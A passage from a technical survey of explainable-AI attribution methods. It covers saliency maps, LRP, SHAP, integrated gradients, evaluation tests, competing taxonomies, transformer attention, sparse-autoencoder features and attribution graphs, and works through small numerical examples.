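The voice and the hum vary independently, so the second input has no covariance with the output and the estimated direction is (1, 0). For networks with ReLUs, PatternNet and PatternAttribution estimate separate directions for when a unit is active and when it is inactive. PatternNet sends the output backward using these directions in place of the weights, and PatternAttribution uses the products of the directions and the weights.

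A test of the idea on the image network VGG-16 measured how well a linear formula could still predict a unit's output from whatever an estimator had left out of the signal. In the higher layers, the learned directions did much better than the weights, which did little better than random directions. However, this measure can't reveal a flaw in an estimator that counts the whole input as signal, because nothing is left over.

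Another test replaced patches of the image with their average colour, in the order given by each heatmap. PatternAttribution with separate directions lowered the network's confidence fastest, by a large margin. The single-direction version did worse than gradient times input and beat only random order, even though it solves the microphone example perfectly, so a method that is correct for a linear model can still do poorly on a deep network.

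Kindermans and colleagues' claim that (1, 0) is the correct explanation of the linear model is also debatable. It correctly shows where the voice is, but the model depends on the second microphone, and silencing that microphone would change the output from 1 to 3. A score of zero would mislead an engineer who wants to know which microphones the model needs.

### A test by units

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, show geoscientists how to tell sensitivity from attribution by their units. Sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while attribution is in units of output. If a network predicts rainfall in millimetres from temperature in degrees, the gradient is in millimetres per degree and an attribution is in millimetres.

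Checking units also works for other scores. If a network's input is in degrees and its output is in millimetres, squared derivatives are in square millimetres per square degree. The signal is part of the input, so it is in degrees. Grad-CAM's products of gradients and activations are in millimetres, like an attribution.

Mamalakis and colleagues use the example $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point where both inputs are zero and the output is 1. The derivatives are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but they attribute the whole output to $X_2$, because $\sin(0) = 0$ and $\cos(0) = 1$. This attribution has the right units, but it depends on how one writes the formula. The function $[\sin(X_1) + 1] + [\cos(X_2) - 1]$ is identical, and the same reasoning would attribute the whole output to $X_1$. Compared with a baseline of zero, neither input contributes anything, because neither differs from the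 baseline.

Scores can also have the right unit and still be poor attributions. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more area in a 65-by-65-pixel image. The network classified more than 99% of test images correctly. Frame pixels had a value of 1 and all others 0, so with a blank baseline, each pixel of a square frame should count toward "square" and each pixel of a circular frame should count against it. The table shows how closely several methods matched this pattern in the images discussed in the paper.

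| Method | Correlation with the known attribution |
|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule in fully connected layers and α = 1, β = 0 in convolutional layers | 0.8–0.9 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | About 0.4 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 throughout | 0.1–0.2 |

All of these scores are in units of the output, so the units test can identify what kind of quantity a method computes, but not whether the method computes it well.

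Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases so that the predictions stayed the same. This moves the zero point, as converting a temperature from kelvins to degrees Celsius does. The gradient didn't change, but gradient times input and most LRP rules now gave zero to the bodies of the frames, because those pixels had become zero. Changing the size of the unit instead changes the gradient and leaves gradient times input the same. For example, measuring a distance in centimetres rather than metres divides the gradient by 100.

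### Heatmaps that recover the photograph

Nie and Zhang tested whether the pictures from deconvolution and guided backpropagation depend on the class. They gave VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and explained the network's scores for the top class and for several randomly chosen classes. The saliency map changed greatly from class to class, while the pictures from deconvolution and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same.

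To find out why, they analysed a small, untrained network with random weights, made up of a layer of filters, a ReLU and an output layer. They proved that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image for every class, while the plain gradient gives random noise. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, about a thousand filters should keep the estimation error below 0.1.

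A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows how this happens. Suppose there are four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each filter feeds two units, one with an output weight of 1 and one with −1. Only the units with filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active for this patch. Each method sends a signal back through some of the units and adds up their filters, each multiplied by its unit's output weight.

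| Method | Units that pass the signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All active units | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution without pooling | All units with a positive output weight | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Active units with a positive output weight | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns twice the original patch because active filters resemble the patch on average, and blocking the negative signals stops the filters from cancelling each other out. Another class would have different random output weights, but about half would still be positive, so the picture would look much the same. The zeros in the table correspond to noise in a larger random network.

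Deconvolution behaves like guided backpropagation in networks with max pooling, because pooling mostly selects active units. It sometimes selects inactive ones, which may explain the odd textures in deconvolution's images. This explanation also fits the observation by Springenberg and colleagues that deconvolution failed without pooling.

Nie and Zhang extend the result to deeper random networks, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because their weights aren't random. The tabby experiment is better evidence about trained networks. The theorem also weakens one argument for the saliency map, that it changes from class to class, because the gradient of an untrained network does too, even though it is only noise.

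### Randomised weights and modified backward rules

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a direct test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the heatmap changed. A heatmap that stays the same can't be showing what the network learned. Guided backpropagation did poorly, as the theorem about random networks would predict.

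Leon Sixt and colleagues (2020) found a more general reason for such failures. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of theoretical work, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) explain that many modified backward rules amount to multiplying the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. These rules include deconvolution, guided backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backprop and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every starting signal in nearly the same direction. The heatmap then depends very little on the class or on the weights of the layers near the output.

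Five layers are enough to show the effect. Suppose that each layer multiplies a signal of two numbers by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The explanation starts with (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other. After five layers, the scores are (122, 121) and (121, 122), so the two heatmaps look identical. If the 1s in the matrix were −1s, the scores would be (122, −121) and (−121, 122), and a different pixel would count in favour of each class.

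The frame experiment produced a similar result in a trained network. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP marked all the frames as positive evidence for the predicted class and as negative evidence for the rejected class. The sign came from the class's raw score, and LRP did not separate the squares from the circles for either class.

However, the most accurate method in that experiment used the same non-negative rule in the convolutional layers. It used LRP's basic rule in the fully connected layers near the output, which probably separated the evidence for and against the class before the non-negative rule was applied. The network also had only three convolutional layers, so the signal had little chance to converge. A backward rule that fails when applied throughout a deep network may therefore still be useful in some of its layers.

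The proof covers a narrower family of methods than some summaries suggest. Deng and colleagues list "LRP-αβ" among the methods that fail, but their definition of the family includes only α = 1 and β = 0. With α = 2 and β = −1, the matrices can have negative entries.

Deng and colleagues report a separate problem with deep Taylor decomposition, drawn from a later analysis. If the reference point around which the method expands each unit is constant, the method reduces to gradient times input. If the point may depend on the input, a suitable choice can produce almost any heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues had pointed out this freedom in choosing the reference point in 2017 and used it to justify learning the point from data.

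Deng and colleagues treat these tests as ways to rule methods out. They argue that failing a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing doesn't show that the method's scores are faithful, and nobody has found a condition that would. For example, random noise computed from the weights would pass the randomisation test, because it would change completely when the weights change.

A failure isn't always conclusive either. If a photograph is black except for one white pixel, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives that pixel all the credit with both the trained and the randomised weights. This is correct in both cases because no other pixel differs from the baseline. An unchanged heatmap is more suspicious when many pixels could have been responsible.

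### Necessity, sufficiency and proportionality

*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) classifies methods by how well their scores predict the effects of removing and restoring pixels. A feature is necessary if the output falls without it, and sufficient if it can produce the output on its own. Fong and Vedaldi use deletion and preservation games to look for regions with these two properties. Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to heatmaps from any method.

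Their example is a model that returns the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ignores $x_3$. All three inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is sufficient for the output of 1, so neither is necessary. The table compares three possible explanations.

| Scores for $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Output as features disappear, highest score first | Output as features return, highest score first |
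|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

A deletion test, such as the one Samek and colleagues used, can't distinguish the explanations in the top two rows, even though the one in the top row gives its highest score to a feature that the model ignores. Restoring the features reveals this mistake but doesn't distinguish the explanations in the bottom two rows.

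Proportionality also takes the sizes of the scores into account. For the model $2x_1 + x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, any explanation that ranks $x_1$ higher has the right order, but only scores in the ratio 2 to 1 are proportional. To measure this, Wang and colleagues remove the highest-scoring pixels until they have used up a share $k$ of the total positive score. They then start again with the lowest-scoring pixels and remove the same share. If $f_{\text{top}}(k)$ and $f_{\text{bottom}}(k)$ are the two resulting outputs, the error is

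$$\big| f_{\text{top}}(k) - f_{\text{bottom}}(k) \big|.$$

They average this over all shares from 0 to 1. For example, if one pixel scores 4 and four others score 1 each, removing the first pixel should change the output as much as removing the other four together.

In tests of VGG-16 on 9,600 ImageNet photographs, no method was best by every criterion. DeepLIFT did relatively well at ranking necessary pixels, and Grad-CAM at ranking sufficient ones. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were not much more proportional than the rest, although both satisfy completeness. This makes sense because completeness fixes only the total of the scores. The method that the paper labels "Saliency Map" is gradient times input, so its result doesn't apply to the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues.

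Guided backpropagation was better at ranking sufficient pixels than necessary ones. Wang and colleagues chose not to interpret this result because the method had failed Adebayo's test. The two findings are compatible, because a picture that outlines the most prominent object may include enough pixels for the network to recognise the object, even if the picture doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

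The distinction between necessary and sufficient pixels matters when someone uses a heatmap to find faults. Suppose a network for recognising stop signs relies on the pole. If the pole is necessary, the network will miss signs that have no pole, and if it is sufficient, the network will detect stop signs wherever there are poles. Wang and colleagues consider the missed signs more dangerous, so they would choose a method that ranks necessary pixels well.

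### Removal as three choices

Covert, Lundberg and Lee's framework for removal-based methods, described in the first section, defines each method by how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results for different sets of features.

| Method | How features disappear | How the method summarises the results |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A fixed value replaces them | Drop in the output when one feature or patch is missing |
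| Prediction difference analysis | The output is an average over plausible values | Drop in the output when one patch is missing |
| SHAP | The output is an average over possible values | Average effect of adding a feature, over all orders |
| RISE | They turn black | Average output when a feature is visible |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur replaces them | The set of features that best preserves the output |

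All five methods usually measure a feature's effect on the score or probability of a class. Other methods measure its effect on the model's error on the correct answer, which can reverse the sign of the feature's score. For example, a tag on a photograph that makes a network more confident in the wrong label has a positive effect on that label's probability but makes the prediction worse.

These choices also affect how stable an explanation is. According to Deng and colleagues, replacing missing features with values that fit the visible ones makes scores less stable under small changes to the input but more stable under small changes to the model. Averages like those in RISE are generally more stable than occlusion or Shapley values under both kinds of change.

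### Dividing an interaction

Occlusion and SHAP differ in their summaries even if they remove features in the same way. Let $F(T)$ be the output when only the features in the set $T$ are present. Both methods have the form

$$R_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} w_T \big[ F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T) \big],$$

with different weights $w_T$. Occlusion puts all the weight on the case where every other feature is present. SHAP spreads it over all the sets.

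Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1^2 x_2$$

with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The output is 0 with neither feature, 2 with only $x_1$, 1 with only $x_2$, and 6 with both. Occlusion gives $x_1$ a score of 6 − 1 = 5. SHAP, with zeros for the missing features, averages this with the effect of adding $x_1$ first, which is 2, and gets 3.5.

An account based on the Taylor series, which Huiqi Deng and colleagues developed before the 2025 survey, explains the difference. It splits the output into the baseline output, an independent effect $\phi(j)$ for each feature and an interaction effect $I(T)$ for each set of features that act together:

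$$f(x) = f(\bar{x}) + \sum_j \phi(j) + \sum_{|T| > 1} I(T).$$

In the example, the independent effects are 2 and 1, and the interaction effect is 3. Methods differ in how they allocate these effects.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Credit for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5 | 4 | 9 | 3 and 3 |
| SHAP, zero baseline | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 and 1 |
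| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 and 3 |

Occlusion counts the interaction twice because removing either feature eliminates it. Gradient times input counts it three times because the slope at the input is steeper than the average slope from the baseline.

The account requires a method to cover every effect, to assign each effect only to the features involved in it, and to divide it fully among those features. Deng and colleagues report that 6 of the 14 methods in the framework meet all three conditions: integrated gradients, expected gradients (which averages integrated gradients over many baselines), both DeepLIFT rules, Shapley values and Deep SHAP. SHAP and integrated gradients still divide the interaction differently.

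A Taylor series also needs a smooth function, and a ReLU network isn't smooth. For the three-pixel network from the first section, the slopes at the black strip give a score of A + B + 3C. This predicts 1.8 for the original strip, but the actual score is 1.3, because the series leaves out the change in slope where $h_1$ reaches zero. Applying the Taylor account to ReLU networks therefore requires a smooth approximation of the network.

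### What the frameworks cover

The survey by Deng and colleagues compares seven mathematical frameworks. The table shows where the survey places the main methods in four of them, including Ancona's, in which a score is a modified gradient times the distance from a baseline.

| Method | Modified gradient times input | Removal | Taylor interactions | Non-negative backward rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
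| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | No | No | No | No |
| PatternNet | No | No | No | No |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | No | No | No | Yes |
| LRP, epsilon rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | Yes | No |
| Occlusion, Shapley values | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LIME, RISE, meaningful perturbations | No | Yes | No | No |

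The other three frameworks concern additive explanations, game theory and gradients along a path. They cover Shapley values and various combinations of LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. None of the seven frameworks includes attention-based explanations, which use the weights some networks compute to combine parts of their input. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a method may fit a framework even if nobody has yet shown that it does.

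Some methods fall outside a framework because of what their scores measure. The removal framework uses only the model's outputs when each feature is either present or missing, so it excludes integrated gradients, which also depends on outputs between those two states. The plain gradient doesn't remove features or divide the output among them, so it fits neither the removal framework nor the Taylor framework.

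Deng and colleagues suggest that a method is more likely to be theoretically sound if it fits more frameworks. Shapley values fit five of the seven frameworks and integrated gradients fit four. But this count partly reflects how much attention theorists have given to each method, and Deng and colleagues say in their survey that a high count doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. LRP's epsilon rule fits three frameworks, yet they list it as violating the conditions of two of those. The plain gradient fits none, although its scores have an exact meaning, the slope of the output at the input.

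## Attempts at a common vocabulary and new uses of the words, 2021–2026

Proving that two methods give the same scores doesn't settle what to call them. From 2021, several researchers tried to establish a common vocabulary, starting from dictionaries, a meeting of experts, or the faults of earlier taxonomies. Over the same years, researchers studying language models gave "feature" and "attribution" new meanings.

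### Explanation and interpretation

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) compares explainable AI with research on adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input that make a network fail. Researchers in that field proposed many defences before agreeing on what counted as an attack, and others quickly broke those defences. The field now aims to state what an attacker knows and how small a change must be to count as "small".

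Palacio and colleagues collected definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" from 12 publications and six dictionaries and similar reference works, and found that many were circular. They define an explanation as the process of describing facts about a model in a way that helps a person understand something related to those facts. The facts must be beyond dispute, such as the values of the weights or of a gradient. An interpretation then assigns meaning to the result.

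The three-pixel strip from the first section shows why the distinction is useful. Its gradient is (0, 0, 3), which can be correctly interpreted to mean that the score rises three times as fast as pixel C's brightness. It would be wrong to interpret the same numbers to mean that C alone produced the score.

The *Handbook* also asks researchers to state a method's inputs and outputs, how it works, and whether its result supports a causal reading. LIME and SHAP both take an input and a prediction and return the weights of a linear model. They differ in how they fit that model and in what the weights mean (local influence for LIME, average contribution for SHAP). Palacio and colleagues argue that neither supports a causal reading, partly because both test the network on unrealistic inputs. This description shows the similarities between the two methods, which the 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta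 and colleagues obscured by putting them in separate groups.

However, the *Handbook* does not set names for the families of feature-importance methods, and its wording varies. Its third example, MDNet, is a network that writes diagnoses for bladder cancer images and pairs each word with a 14-by-14 grid of weights over the image. Palacio and colleagues variously call this grid an attention matrix, an attribution map and a sensitivity map.

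They also overstate their case when they claim that their definition guarantees fidelity because an explanation applies a well-defined function to true facts. Guided backpropagation is a well-defined function of the weights and activations, yet Nie and Zhang found that it mostly reconstructs the input image.

### A taxonomy from a round table

Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, wanted terms that lawyers and sociologists could share with engineers. They invited 18 experts to a public online meeting in April 2021 and then wrote definitions for eight fields, including law, ethics, healthcare and machine learning. They use the example of a "transparent" car to show how fields understand the same word differently. An engineer thinks of pistons and how the parts make up the engine, while a legislator thinks of what the driver is told about starting,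 stopping and steering.

Graziani and colleagues define an AI system as interpretable if someone can translate its workings and outcomes into language people understand "without affecting the validity of the system". They borrow the idea of a validity-preserving translation from mathematical logic. Under this definition, interpretability is a property of a system, and a post hoc explanation is one way to obtain it. For Palacio and colleagues, by contrast, interpretation is something people do to an explanation. Graziani and colleagues quote the *Handbook*'s definition of interpretation in their introduction and list both of its definitions in a long table of competing ones, but they write their own. They say they don't want to impose one taxonomy over another.

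They treat feature importance inconsistently, grouping post hoc methods by the form of the explanation in one table and techniques by scope in another.

| Method | Family by form | Family by scope |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Feature attribution | Local surrogate |
| SHAP | Feature attribution | Feature importance (global) |
| Grad-CAM | Feature attribution | Saliency map (local) |

The first table also gives SHAP as an example of local interpretability, while the other classifies it as global. The text recommends local techniques for achieving interpretability, but a further table marks none of the four local families as providing it. The text and this further table therefore conflict on whether a saliency map makes a system interpretable.

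The legal part of the paper reports an analysis by Adrien Bibal and colleagues, who distinguish four levels of explanation that the law may require of private decision-makers: the main features behind a decision, all the features, how the features combine, and an understandable representation of the whole model. A list of importance scores can meet the first two levels but not the third, because scores of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B don't show that A alone is bright enough to keep a hidden unit switched off.

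International standards are about as general as the definition by Graziani and colleagues. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI terms, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. The definition gives no criterion for importance, so either a slope or a share of the output could count as a measure of it. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification, describes approaches to explainability for different users and stages of a system's life.

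### Merging the surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel tried to combine the existing taxonomies instead of writing new definitions. They checked the titles of the first 300 Google Scholar results for each search, read the promising abstracts, and followed references. This gave them over 70 surveys, from which they built a taxonomy with three parts: the problem, the "explanator" that produces the explanation, and the metrics for judging it. The taxonomy is meant to help people choose a method by its properties, such as whether it needs access to the model's internals.

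The merger preserved some old confusions about feature importance. Schwalbe and Finzel list the gradient of Baehrens and colleagues as "Sensitivity Analysis" and that of Simonyan and colleagues as "Backpropagation", although both are derivatives of a class output with respect to the input. They describe the second as a successor to the deconvnet and say it approximately reconstructs the input by inverting pooling and convolution. But a saliency map is not a reconstruction, and even the deconvnet's flipped filters do not invert a convolution. They also present LRP as a generalisation of backpropagation, so their grouping resembles Grün's deconvolutional class.

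They also widen the word "surrogate" to cover any helper model from which a post hoc method derives its explanation, even one that approximates only the importance of the inputs. They hold that every post hoc method uses such a model, so a gradient heatmap would also come from a surrogate. Samek and Müller used the word more narrowly, for methods such as LIME.

### Ten taxonomies and a replacement

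The terms that surveys share may be faulty. In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2021) examined ten taxonomies and found problems in all of them. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of them were classified differently. LIME, for example, is usually classed as local, but Das and Rad class it as both local and global.

Søgaard looks for three kinds of fault:

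- **Redundancy.** Molnar separates model-agnostic from model-specific methods and post hoc methods from intrinsic ones. But every model-agnostic method is post hoc, so the second label adds nothing to the first.
- **Incompleteness.** Das and Rad divide methods into gradient-based and perturbation-based, and some methods are neither.
- **Inconsistency.** The 2020 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists hidden semantics beside rules and examples. Hidden semantics concerns a part of the model, while rules and examples are forms that an explanation can take.

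He also objects to "post hoc", one of the most widely shared terms. It means "after the prediction" for a method that explains one prediction and "after training" for a method that explains a whole model.

His replacement has two dimensions. A method is global if it fits new parameters by minimising an objective over a sample of data, and otherwise local. It is backward if it sends gradients, relevance or a similar signal back through the network, and otherwise forward. The gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP are all local and backward. Attention weights are local and forward. Occlusion would also be local and forward, since it only alters the input and runs the network again. For feature importance, the scheme is therefore close to Ancona's division into backpropagation and perturbation.

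The definitions are clearer than most, but Søgaard doesn't apply them consistently. LIME fits a linear model, which should make it global, yet he lists it as local. He lists influence functions, which estimate the effect of training examples, as forward, although the standard calculation uses gradients. Moving them to the backward group would contradict his observation that local backward methods always attribute importance to the input.

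He also says that methods in different categories can't be equivalent. Their procedures can't be, but the methods can still produce the same scores. For example, in a ReLU network, SmoothGrad gives the same scores as a linear model fitted to the network's outputs for noisy inputs, although SmoothGrad is a backward method and the fitted model is not.

He also concludes that local methods can't be unfaithful, because they only read quantities off the network and don't try to imitate it. People can still misinterpret those quantities. His argument is close to the *Handbook*'s claim about fidelity and has the same weakness, since reading a number correctly doesn't make it informative about the decision.

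### Sorting by the user's question

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, classify explanations by what the user wants to know, using two axes. The first is the reference frame, which is pointwise for "Why husky?" and contrastive for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" The second is granularity, which can be a single class, such as husky, or a group of classes, such as dogs.

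A small linear example shows how much the question matters. Suppose a classifier uses a husky's fur pattern $F$ and a dog-shaped body $B$, both equal to 1, and computes

$$S_{\text{husky}} = 2F + 5B, \qquad S_{\text{shih-tzu}} = -F + 5B.$$

The table applies gradient times input to three questions.

| Question | Quantity to explain | Fur pattern | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | $S_{\text{husky}}$ | 2 | 5 |
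| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | $S_{\text{husky}} - S_{\text{shih-tzu}}$ | 3 | 0 |
| Why dog? | $S_{\text{husky}} + S_{\text{shih-tzu}}$ | 1 | 10 |

The body matters most for the first question but not at all for the second, because both breeds have it. Elisha and colleagues adapt existing methods by applying them to differences and sums of class scores. Their contrastive Grad-CAM, for example, takes gradients of the difference between two raw class scores and omits the final ReLU to keep evidence for the other class.

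Their formula for explaining why a photograph shows a sports car and not another car seems to give the wrong answer. It subtracts the sum of the other car classes' scores from the sports car score. Their car group has ten classes, so if a car-shaped body adds 5 to the raw score of each, its contribution becomes 5 − 45 = −40, and it appears to be strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the average of the other nine scores would give zero, which is right for a feature that all ten classes share.

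Whether an explanation is pointwise or contrastive also depends on which output the researcher explains. In a two-class classifier, the gradient of one class's probability is proportional to the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. Asking "Why husky?" about the probability is therefore already asking why husky rather than the other class.

To test the methods, Elisha and colleagues blacken the highest-ranked 10% of an image's pixels, then continue in steps of 10% up to 90%, and measure how the class probabilities change. They propose a metric for each of four questions. The table gives results for three of the ten methods on ImageNet photographs and the ResNet-50 network, with higher scores being better.

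| Metric | Question | IIA | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why sports car and not convertible? | 25.07 | 22.64 | 13.48 |
| CGC | Why sports car and not other cars? | 5.38 | 4.52 | 2.68 |
| PGS | Why car? | 46.17 | 42.58 | 27.64 |
| CGS | Why car and not truck? | 36.4 | 32.5 | 23.5 |

Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends integrated gradients to several layers, came first on all four metrics for every network and dataset. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop IIA. It came third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric, which Elisha and colleagues took as a sign that CDROP may be flawed. It may be, but their new metrics need more support than a ranking they expected.

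They also conclude from the higher PGS and CGS scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the scores can't be compared this way. PGS averages the drop in probability over a group of at least five classes, and the probabilities of all classes sum to 1, so the average drop can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. The reported value of 46.17 must be on another scale, which the formula doesn't give.

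The paper's subtitle calls the taxonomy "cognitive human aligned", but the experiments involved no users. They show how networks respond to black pixels, but did not test whether people ask these questions or understand the resulting maps.

The taxonomy separates questions that earlier surveys combined, but it doesn't separate methods that compute slopes from methods that compute shares of the output. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are all "pointwise". Integrated gradients counts as pointwise even though it compares the photograph with a baseline image, because the reference frame concerns alternative classes, not alternative inputs.

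Elisha and colleagues cite none of the four earlier attempts at a common vocabulary, and new frameworks keep appearing. Adriano Lucieri and Andreas Dengel, who co-wrote the *Handbook*, also worked on *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review that offers a framework for evaluating explanations. Some names for families of methods do recur. Elisha and colleagues describe activation-based, perturbation-based and path-integration methods, and Byra and Skibbe, also in 2025, use the first two names along with "propagation-based".

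### Attention and relevance in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, attention lets a token collect information from other tokens. The attention weights for one token add up to 1, so they look like importance scores. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether these weights explain anything. That year, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

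An attention weight scales a token's value but doesn't show how large that value is. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 20. The weighted sum is 2, and all of it comes from the token with the smaller weight.

Attention rollout, by Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema (2020), combines the weights from all layers. If $A_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix, it calculates

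$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1.$$

The identity matrix is there because each token also keeps a copy of its own information. For example, with two tokens and two identical layers, suppose the first token attends to itself with weight 0.2 and to the second token with weight 0.8, while the second attends only to itself. After averaging with the identity, the first token's weights are 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for the second token. After both layers, they are 0.36 and 0.64.

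Rollout gives the same scores for every class because it doesn't use the model's output. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf (2021) made a class-specific method, Transformer Attribution, by combining attention weights with relevance propagation. When Elisha and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with the image transformer ViT-Base, it scored 18.47 on CCS, compared with 14.66 for a version of rollout that includes gradients.

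LRP needs new rules for transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For a product such as 2 × 3, gradient times input gives each factor the full 6, for a total of 12. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues (2024) avoid this double counting in AttnLRP by splitting the relevance equally, giving each factor 3. As with image networks, "LRP" for a transformer can therefore refer to different methods, depending on the rules chosen.

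### Features inside the network

A "feature" in a heatmap is part of the input, but in research on the internal workings of language models the word usually means a pattern in the network's activations. The second meaning is older than these models. Graziani and colleagues use both meanings in the names of neighbouring families of methods. "Feature attribution" methods score inputs, while "feature visualization" methods produce pictures of what the network has learned.

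Trenton Bricken and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, gave the internal meaning a practical form in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a) \, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(a)$ is how active that feature is. For example, if $b$ is zero and the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activations (3, 1) are 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some that responded to DNA sequences or Hebrew text.

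Readers already know what a pixel or a word in a heatmap is, but they have to infer what a learned direction means, usually from the texts that activate it most. Interpreting the direction's importance score therefore depends on that inference, which may be wrong even if the score is right.

### Attribution to data, components and sources

Attribution has also spread beyond the input. Training-data attribution scores each training example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang (2017) estimated these scores with influence functions, which approximate how a prediction's error would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as filters or attention heads. Harshay Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry (2024) define it by how disabling a part changes the network's output.

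These scores can all describe the same output. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight, and training sets the weight to the average of two values, 1 and 3. The weight is 2, so an input of 5 gives an output of 10.

| What is removed | New output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The input (set to 0) | 0 | 10 |
| The weight (set to 0) | 0 | 10 |
| The training value 3 | 5 | 5 |
| The training value 1 | 15 | −5 |

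Adding scores across these kinds of attribution makes no sense, because the input and the weight each account for the whole output. However, Shichang Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Bridges, Not Walls* that attribution to inputs, training data and components all use the same techniques, namely perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. They propose unifying the methods while keeping a separate name for each object that receives a score.

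Attribution to sources is harder to fit into a common vocabulary. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) defines a statement as attributable to a document if a reader would agree that "according to" the document, the statement is true. A person can check this without access to the model. The document may support the statement even if the model never used it, as when a model answers from memory and adds a suitable citation afterwards.

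Theodora Worledge and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a model's output, from contributive attribution, which identifies what caused the output. ContextCite, by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024), is contributive. It removes random sets of sentences from the text given to a language model, measures how the probability of the answer changes, and fits a linear model to the results. This is nearly the same method as LIME, but it removes sentences instead of image patches.

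Attribution graphs, introduced by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), combine the new meaning of "feature" with an old meaning of "attribution". The method replaces parts of a language model with a more readable approximation made of learned features, then draws the connections between tokens, features and the output for one piece of text. The number on a connection is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by its total weight on the later one. The incoming numbers add up to the later feature's input, apart from constants and approximation errors, much as relevance adds up from layer to layer in LRP. This arithmetic requires holding the attention weights fixed, so the graph can show what information passed from one token to another but not why the model attended to the earlier token.
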